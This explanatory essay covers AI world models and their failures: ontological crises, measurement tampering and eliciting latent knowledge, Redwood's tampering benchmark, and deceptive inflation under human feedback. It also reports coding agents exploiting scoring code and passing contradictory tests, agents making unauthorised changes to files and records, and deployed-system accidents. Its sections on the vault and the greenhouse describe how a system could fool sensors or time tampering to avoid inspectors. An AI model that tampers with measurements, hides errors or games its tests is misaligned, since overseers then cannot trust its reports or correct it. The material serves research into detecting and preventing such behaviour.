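Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's 2024 *big world hypothesis* is that in many problems the environment is vastly larger than any agent in it. The agent can't represent the best policy even in principle, so it must approximate. Faster computers don't remove this limit, partly because other agents in the environment have faster computers too. Javed and Sutton conclude that such an agent should keep learning and track the part of the world it currently faces, instead of looking for one final solution.

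Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's work on *embedded agency* starts from the fact that an agent is part of its environment. Even a perfect memory therefore can't hold a complete model of that environment. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible contents, but a world consisting of that memory and one more bit has 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible states, so at least two states must correspond to the same contents. In practice, designers often leave the machine itself out of its model. A controller whose model omits its own hardware can't predict that the misting system will short-circuit it.

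### When a goal loses its meaning

Learning a more detailed model can also leave the reward undefined. Suppose the greenhouse's first model has a variable with two values, "insects" and "no insects", and the reward is higher for "no insects". A better model distinguishes whitefly from the tiny wasps that growers release to kill them. The old reward depends on a variable that the new model doesn't have, and nobody has specified whether a greenhouse full of wasps is good or bad.

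Peter de Blanc named this an *ontological crisis* in 2011. An ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. He proposed translating between the old and new states so that the two models behave as similarly as possible, then giving each new state the average value of the old states it translates to. In the old model, "insects" led to crop losses. Wasps don't damage the crop, so the translation would probably match them with "no insects", which is what a grower wants.

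It works here only because the grower didn't want insects because they can damage the crop. If the concern was instead that customers dislike finding insects in their salad, wasps would be nearly as bad as whitefly. The old model didn't distinguish between these two reasons, so comparing how the models behave can't show which one is right, and somebody has to ask the grower.

### The case against alarm

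Every useful model leaves out nearly everything. The cooling program at the Trane sites did not use most of the available measurements, and the simulator for the tokamak's two plasmas left out their pressure, yet both controllers worked. Leaving out a variable causes harm only if people care about it, the system's actions change it, and nobody notices and corrects the damage in time.

Each condition often fails. Many omitted variables don't matter or have no connection with the task. Others are hard to damage without also damaging the objective, as when a sick plant bears less fruit. Owners may also notice the damage, because a model that keeps overestimating the harvest gives them a reason to look for what is missing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that evidence for one step of a path to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the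 rest of the path. For example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that a fixed proxy stays in use indefinitely, and the remedies they propose drop that assumption.

This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a danger, but it is less reassuring about large systems. If a model omits 1,000 variables, and each of the three conditions holds independently for one variable in ten, the expected number of harmful omissions is still one. In practice the conditions aren't independent, because a variable that nobody measures is more likely to be missing from the model, and damage to it is more likely to go uncorrected. A more capable system also has more ways to affect each variable.

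### How often does it happen?

The best recent evidence comes from language-model agents that work with files, email and calendars, where a program can check everything the agent changed. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 150 harmless requests. In one, the agent had to append one file to a second with a script that wouldn't add the text again if run twice. It met this requirement by emptying the second file. The tested agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm the testers were looking for.

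The result shows that stronger models still cause harm in many of the cases found with weaker ones. The gap doesn't measure how often agents do damage in ordinary use, because the builders adjusted each request until an earlier agent completed the task and also caused harm, then kept the 150 best of 1,046 such cases.

*Task Success Is Not Enough (2026)* gives lower figures. It tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks and counted any change that the user hadn't authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. The figure for unambiguous tasks was 4.1%. These tasks contained traps too, and an unauthorised change isn't always harmful. The models are also some months older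 than the newest ones.

Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made such changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Unauthorised changes were also about twice as common when the task involved linked records, such as a series of meetings or a ticket connected to an email.

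Both sets of failures seem more likely to come from agents giving the side effect too little weight, or failing to use information they had, than from gaps in the modelled state. An agent that writes a command to empty a file almost certainly predicts that the file will be empty. In the office tasks, every model received the full starting state as text, including the second email that made a request ambiguous, and was told to ask when in doubt. The models still acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases.

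*LatentRiskBench (2026)* examines actions by business agents that look harmless on their own and turn out to be risky only once a checker reconstructs the state of the surrounding systems. It uses cases written to have this property, so it doesn't measure how common such actions are either. Accidents with deployed systems are evidence that harmful omissions occur outside tests, but estimating a rate would also require counting the uneventful runs and checking what they changed. That check would still miss damage to anything nobody had thought to record.

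## What if the system changes the measurements instead of the world?

Checking what an agent changed means relying on records, and an agent that can edit files can often edit the records too. Similarly, a greenhouse computer whose reward depends on a thermometer can use its heater to warm the whole greenhouse or only the thermometer.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

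A tomato plant's weight is a fair guide to its health as long as nobody is rewarded for making plants heavier. A computer rewarded for weight can water the plants heavily just before weighing them, which makes them heavier but not healthier. A more extreme option is to press on the scale, which leaves the plants unchanged. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *measurement tampering* for cases in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of a good result.

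Whether tampering is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Suppose that heating the greenhouse overnight costs €40, warming only the thermometer costs €1, and both produce the same reading. A planner that maximises the reading minus the cost will warm the thermometer, provided its world model is good enough to include that option. If inspectors catch tampering on 10% of nights and the penalty is €500, tampering costs €51 a night on average, so heating is cheaper. But if the planner can predict which nights the inspectors will come, it can tamper on all the others for €1 a night.

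### A diamond in a vault

The best-known statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. It describes an imaginary AI system that runs a vault to protect a diamond. The system's world model, the *predictor*, uses the images so far from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

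Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the raters have to judge them by the video. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and then feed the camera a false image, so the video would look perfect. But to predict that video accurately, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal numbers. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting that information out.

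The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on scenes simple enough that they can be sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer truthfully about complicated ones.

Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into an answer. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

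| Scene | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the camera image | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Training changes a reporter only when its answers differ from people's labels. Both reporters match every label on the simple scenes, so they have the same loss. Adding the third kind of scene would penalise the truthful reporter, because people fooled by the image would label it "yes".

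Training might still produce the direct translator if translating is simpler than simulating a person. Christiano and his co-authors find this plausible at first sight, but whether it is true depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the reporter has to work out which points make up "the diamond". Training is more likely to produce the simulator when this translation is harder.

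The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked the public for solutions in early 2022 and gave prizes to 32 of the 197 proposals it received, according to its *ELK prize results*. One prize-winning idea uses a series of thefts in which a screen showing a fake picture goes up in front of the camera faster each time. Once the screen is fast enough to go up between two frames, the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", although the event has hardly changed. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal numbers barely move. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its information as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes, so a truthful reporter's answers would jump too.

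ARC rejects a method if it can describe a possible case in which the method fails. These counterexamples therefore don't show how likely a method is to fail with a real network.

### More sensors

To make tampering harder to hide, the vault's owner could install extra cameras and microphones, leave their readings out of the predictor's training, and show them only to the people who label the scenes. The labellers would then be able to see some tampering that fools the main camera.

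Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that the reporter could learn a better human simulator, one that predicts the readings of all the sensors and then gives the answer a person would draw from them. It would have to infer that the extra sensors exist, but it might notice them or deduce their likely positions from the owner's past behaviour, much as the greenhouse computer predicts the inspector's visits. It wouldn't need to be exactly right, since it could assume a sensor is there whenever it is in doubt.

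Secrecy isn't essential, however. If the vault has enough sensors of different kinds, and engineers have spent years looking for ways to fool them, fooling them all may be harder than protecting the diamond. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* treats this as a serious reply. Other AI systems could help to design the sensors and search for flaws. The owner could also reject any plan whose records contain something odd that the system could have avoided, even without proof of tampering.

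The same article gives two reasons not to rely on this. First, the definition of a sensor reading may fail. If a reading is whatever number ends up in a data centre's files, a system that took over the data centre could write any number there, however good the cameras were. Second, ARC considers it dangerous to depend on AI systems that would tamper if they could and are stopped only by a balance of physical power. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance.

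The second worry seems more serious for very capable systems than for present ones. If a greenhouse computer controls only heaters and vents, the owner can solve the problem by making tampering cost €51, but that works only until somebody gives the computer a cheaper way to tamper.

### Two causes of the same reading

Normally the camera shows a diamond because light reflects off a diamond that stays where it is. If a thief substitutes a convincing fake between two frames, the picture is the same but has a different cause. The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to detect this difference by finding an explanation for why the predictor expects to see the diamond in ordinary scenes, then checking whether that explanation still holds for each new plan. People wouldn't have to understand how the tampering worked, only that the usual explanation no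 longer applied.

The method needs an exact definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have. It also needs a way to tell the two causes apart in practice, and a test for prime numbers shows how that might fail. To test n, choose a smaller number a and find the remainder when you divide aⁿ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most numbers that aren't prime fail for many choices of a, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice.

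Someone who knew only this test could ask a program for a prime with some rare property and get a number like 561. The test result would be accurate, but the person would wrongly conclude that the number was prime, just as with the fake diamond. Better tests distinguish 561 from the primes, but mathematicians used the simpler one for a long time before finding efficient replacements in the 1970s. ARC's article on distinguishing mechanisms estimates about a 20% chance that some exact version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering.

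Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) proved limits for a related problem, in which an attacker has given a program a *backdoor*, a hidden change that makes it misbehave on a particular input. A defender sees the program and an input, and must decide whether that input triggers the backdoor. With unlimited computing time, the defender can succeed if the share of inputs the backdoor affects shrinks faster than 1/d, where d (the VC dimension) measures how many different patterns of answers that type of program can produce. If the defender's method has to run in a reasonable time, certain cryptographic assumptions imply that no method works for every program of moderate size. A method might still work on the networks that people actually train.

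### Redwood's benchmark

In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research studied this problem experimentally using four datasets. Each has a *trusted* part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* part, where sometimes every measurement indicates success although the outcome didn't happen. The task is to separate these fake successes from real ones without seeing any true labels in the untrusted part.

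| Dataset | Question | Measurements | A fake success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a short program leave the diamond object in a list? | The list's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed description | The program swaps the diamond for a hard rock and overwrites the other two readings |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story really reach its profit target? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The AI forges the evidence |
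| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition that triggers three edits? | Whether the edited text has three matching features | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description requires? | The results of its test cases | An "add" function returns 2x, and the tests try only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

The team first trained language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements. They tried several ways of turning each model into a tampering detector, and the most successful relied on examples of failed tampering. If one measurement shows a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered, so the team trained a probe to tell these conflicting cases from trusted ones. They hoped the probe would also flag cases where the tampering had succeeded and all the measurements agreed.

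Another probe learned to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake successes would differ most from the trusted ones. A third method removed information about the combined measurements from the model's internal numbers before training the probe, so the probe had to rely on other information. A fourth, *exclusion fine-tuning*, left untrusted failures out of part of the training, to make the model less likely to use signs of tampering in its overall verdict.

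The score was the chance that a detector rated a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond programs, all four methods beat simple baselines such as training only on trusted data. On the stories, the probe for conflicting measurements did best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. The conflict probe also beat the baselines on text properties. On function correctness, the simple baselines beat the new methods. The models were poor at predicting even the test results on that task, and a probe cannot find information about an error if the model never detected it.

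The researchers created the fake successes themselves, with templates and a language model, because no AI in the experiment had learned to tamper. Two of the datasets also lacked clear traces of failed tampering, and the best method relies on those traces. The models are very small by today's standards, so the benchmark is now more useful for its design than for its scores.

### When people can see only part of the work

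Human ratings of an AI system's work are also measurements, and the system controls much of what the raters see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer. The usual method assumes that the raters saw everything that happened.

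Let J(π) be the true average value of policy π and J_obs(π) its value as it appears to the evaluator. The evaluator overestimates some outcomes, by E⁺ on average, and underestimates others, by E⁻, so

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Training finds the policy with the highest J_obs. If this policy has a lower J than the best policy, and the best policy has a lower J_obs, then the gap between J_obs and J is larger for the trained policy. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher than the best policy's, or its E⁻ lower. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*, where the evaluator overestimates more, and the second *overjustification*, where the system sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Neither term implies that the system intends anything. The result assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

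In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install a package called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If this hides a failure, there is a further penalty, taken here as 1 point. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it hid a failure, for a total of −5.

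Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or failure. The evaluator then estimates that a silent log is worth −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. The table compares this case with one in which success is rare and the evaluator is suspicious.

| Policy | True value: 50% success, 50% suspicion | Apparent value | True value: 10% success, 90% suspicion | Apparent value |
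|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. Suspicion above 5/6 (about 83%) would make the honest installation look better. In the second case, the agent should stop after the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator would take the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore selects an installation that will probably fail but whose errors would appear in the log. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

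### Can training allow for what people saw?

If the training system had access to what the evaluator believed after reading each log, it could try to infer the true value of each course of events from the evaluator's comparisons between logs. This works when every change to the rewards that alters the relative value of two courses of events also alters at least one comparison. Otherwise, the same feedback fits several sets of rewards that differ in those relative values.

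The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be discarded, so the evaluator's feedback depends only on an average of the values of success with errors hidden and success with errors shown. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, adding 100 points to the first and subtracting 100 from the second changes none of the evaluator's comparisons. An agent trained on those altered rewards would hide errors, even though the training system had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

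A second example, installing a package called NumPy, passes. A silent log means either that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent skipped it. But the system can calculate the value of skipping from other logs, which show the rewards for each stage. It can then find the value of a silent success by subtracting skipping's share from the average for the silent log.

Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four settings, two with CUDA and two with NumPy. The ordinary method chose a wrong policy in all four. The method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs chose the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback was still ambiguous. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. These beliefs are hard to learn in practice because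 they differ between people, and someone who skims a log of several thousand lines doesn't form a belief about every state of the computer.

### Coding agents and their tests

Agents that write software provide the most direct evidence of this behaviour in real models, because their scores often come from test programs they can read or edit. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. One research task asked for a faster program, but the model found the answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned that.

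Later that year, the benchmark ImpossibleBench changed the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A program could pass only by breaking the instructions, for instance by altering a test or treating its inputs as a special case. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Since no task could be passed honestly, the figure doesn't estimate how often the model cheats on ordinary work. Both models are now more than a year old. The wide range of rates suggests that how often a model cheats depends heavily on the design of the task and the model's access to the scoring.

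### A society that gets what it measures

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) extends the argument from single systems to whole societies. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for goals that they can't, such as helping Bob decide whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Police forces would get better at reducing reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints, and companies at raising profits, eventually by manipulating customers.

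People would notice some of these failures and correct the measures. But as the economy grew more complicated, the corrections would also require trial and error against some measurable target. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because the appearance of prosperity is also easy to measure.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this is likely enough to worry about. It takes the argument to be that progress on easily measured goals will outpace progress on other goals, and it doesn't call any of its objections decisive. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objects that a single vivid story can draw attention away from other risks, such as AI systems permanently locking in people's mistaken values. Christiano replies that he meant the essay to cover only what happens if AI systems don't try to do what their operators want.

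Carl Shulman objects there that the slow decline would be unstable. If people have AI systems that are fairly well aligned with their wishes, they will use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as manipulative social media. If they can no longer do this, they will soon lose nearly all control. Shulman also asks why systems trained to produce acceptable videos wouldn't simply corrupt the cameras. Christiano answers that most ways of corrupting sensors pass through stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise, so this check would fail only quite late. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

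The disagreement depends on whether people could still tell that something needed correcting. Shulman's optimistic scenario requires some measurements that nobody has a reason to distort. Researchers could look for the problem early in crime statistics, because surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime can be kept separate from police budgets and promotions. If reported crime fell sharply where police adopted AI systems but the crime rate in the surveys stayed level, that would be evidence for Christiano's account.

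## What has gone wrong when deployed systems misread the world?

An AI system can do serious harm without anyone tampering with its measurements. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software misinterpreted the sensor data.

### A pedestrian without a goal

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the crash from the car's logs.

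The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its recent positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along a lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

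| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
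| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A single position reading can't give a velocity, as with the trolley on its track. Each time the software changed its classification of a woman walking across the road, it was left with one reading and treated her as stationary. This is a case of missing variables, because the modelled state had no goal for someone crossing there and kept losing her direction of travel. The software could have predicted the crossing from her measured speed only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

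The car had enough time to stop. Based on the logged speeds and distances, it was about 108 metres away when the radar first detected her, and it needed roughly 40 metres to stop within the software's braking limits.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within those limits. It then waited a full second before braking, as designed, because its designers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the employee time to take over, but the software didn't alert the employee when the delay began. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Because it couldn't, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

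Volvo's own emergency braking was off because it could have interfered with Uber's system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, not the software, as the probable cause. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The contributing factors were Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Uber expected its experimental software to make mistakes and relied on one person to catch them, though people watching a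 machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention.

### A collision misread

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres).

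Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three software errors that Exponent found. The software modelled the woman's location, the part of the car that made contact with her, and the car's own position, but it got all three wrong.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a scraped door, since a stopped car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. Here it was disastrous, because a person was under the car. Suppose blocking a lane does 1 unit of harm and dragging a person does 10,000. Moving is then worthwhile only if the probability that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000, so the car shouldn't move just because the collision was probably a side impact.

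Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The company said that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground, the cars could try to pull over when they should have stayed still, according to NHTSA records.

The company also gave some regulators an incomplete account, saying in early communications only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges in its own statement that one reason the state gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. The chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

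Much of the public evidence comes from reports that Cruise paid for. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that reviewed the company's response had both Cruise and GM as clients, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. This matters less for the three errors Exponent reported, which embarrass Cruise, than for questions about who else knew what.

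### Houses bought on a forecast

The property company Zillow ran a business that bought houses from their owners, made small repairs and resold them. It based its offers on forecasts of what each house would sell for several months later. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing the business and cutting about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter, because it had paid more for many of them than it now expected to sell them for.

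Earlier that year, the forecasts had been wrong in the other direction. Prices rose faster than Zillow expected, and its houses sold at a better profit than planned. Then price growth slowed. The sales data recorded the boom accurately, but the rule they supported for how prices change stopped holding, so this was an error in the dynamics.

A forecast error costs money only when somebody acts on it, and Zillow had been buying houses based on its forecasts much more often. It bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. A shortage of builders delayed repairs, so Zillow held houses for longer and had to forecast prices further ahead. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zillow had also deliberately raised its offers to catch up with Opendoor, a competitor, which would make some of the overpayment a management decision rather than a model error.

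Selection made matters worse, because owners were more likely to accept offers that were too high. Suppose every house is worth $400,000, Zillow's estimates are typically $20,000 too high or too low, and it offers the estimated price. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that, Zillow will overpay by about $16,000 on each house it buys, even though its estimates are right on average. Real owners know less than this, and some will accept less for a quick sale, but the effect is still the same kind that occurs when a planner chooses the policy its model overrates most.

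Opendoor had no comparable write-down that quarter in the same market, which suggests that Zillow's own choices explain much of the loss. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose and the market turned again. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, had said that the company could not predict prices accurately enough to make the business safe. When Zillow closed it, the company was deciding how much money to risk on such forecasts, and a better forecast for one quarter would not have settled that question.

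### An old record in Minab

The deadliest of these cases also has the least official information. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts are higher.

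The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guards base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. A *Washington Post* analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and notes a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The information needed to classify the building correctly had therefore been publicly available for about nine years.

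The evidence that the missile was American is also strong. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two officials in describing a preliminary military finding that the US was responsible for the strike. President Trump said that month that he thought Iran had done it. In May, Shalev reports, the head of US Central Command said the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

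The UN's fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The United States did not reply to the mission's three letters. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence.

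*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the most detailed account of the causes, which comes from Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's review. According to the officials, US databases still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users apparently expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, although nobody has explained why.

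Other sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time for checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the launch.

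Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. That may be true in the sense that Maven did what the contract required. But after the strike, Palantir added functions that look for inconsistencies in a target's records, and these have reportedly caught some already. This suggests that an automatic check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. The Next Web reported in June that Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

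If the press accounts are right, this was a stale value, and ranking the targets better would not have fixed it because the record itself was false. Old records need the prediction step of the belief calculation, which makes an observation less certain as time passes. If 2% of military buildings change to civilian use each year, a building last checked ten years ago has about an 82% chance of still being military. The nearly 1-in-5 chance of hitting civilians is a reason to check again. In a database that stores only "military", that old record carries the same weight as one from yesterday.

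### School buses and dark traffic lights

The newest cases involve Waymo's driverless taxis, which the company has also recalled over problems with flooded roads and construction zones. In October 2025, US regulators opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the car couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign from there. If so, the car's failure to detect flashing lights didn't show that they were off.

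A blocked view is unlikely to explain the other cases. Austin's school district reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including several after Waymo updated its software. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026, after the district reported more cases.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent requests for a remote employee to confirm what the sensors had detected. The power cut caused so many requests at once that answers came late.

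A shared support team can be overwhelmed even if each car handles a dark junction correctly. Suppose 20 employees each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If the fleet normally sends 10 a minute, nobody waits. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem, because the test leaves out how many other cars are requesting help. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

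### What case reports can and can't show

A good investigation can show how a system failed. The NTSB could trace the Tempe crash to particular rules in Uber's software because the car had logged each time it reclassified an object. Uber then changed those rules so that the software kept an object's history after reclassifying it and could brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Establishing what would have happened otherwise is harder, because the answer usually comes from another model. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. Investigators can check the braking speeds in the car's log, but the 14 mph figure depends on how well Waymo's own model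 represents human drivers.

We can learn much less from case reports about how often such failures happen. Uber's cars had one fatal crash in about 50,000 trips on the Tempe route, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 9,000 and one in 2 million. The estimate of one in 50,000 is also biased upwards, because people counted trips on that route only after somebody had died there, and Uber was testing on other routes and in other cities too.

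Earlier incidents would have given little warning. Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the fatal crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and no test car hit a pedestrian. If the software had lost track of other people who crossed safely ahead of or behind the car, those errors might never have appeared on a list of incidents.

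Other counts of failures have similar gaps. Calculating a rate from the 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars requires the number of stopped buses the cars met. Nobody has published how many of the other targets on Iran's first-day list were also based on outdated records. Reports of language-model agents that acted on real systems during tests have the same limits.

Crash rates are a better guide to overall safety because they also account for miles driven without incident. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The second estimate is based on few crashes, so its margin of error is wide, from 39% to 99%. Waymo chose the method and supplied the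 data, though US rules also require companies to report such crashes to the government. Modest flaws in the comparison seem unlikely to explain such a large advantage.

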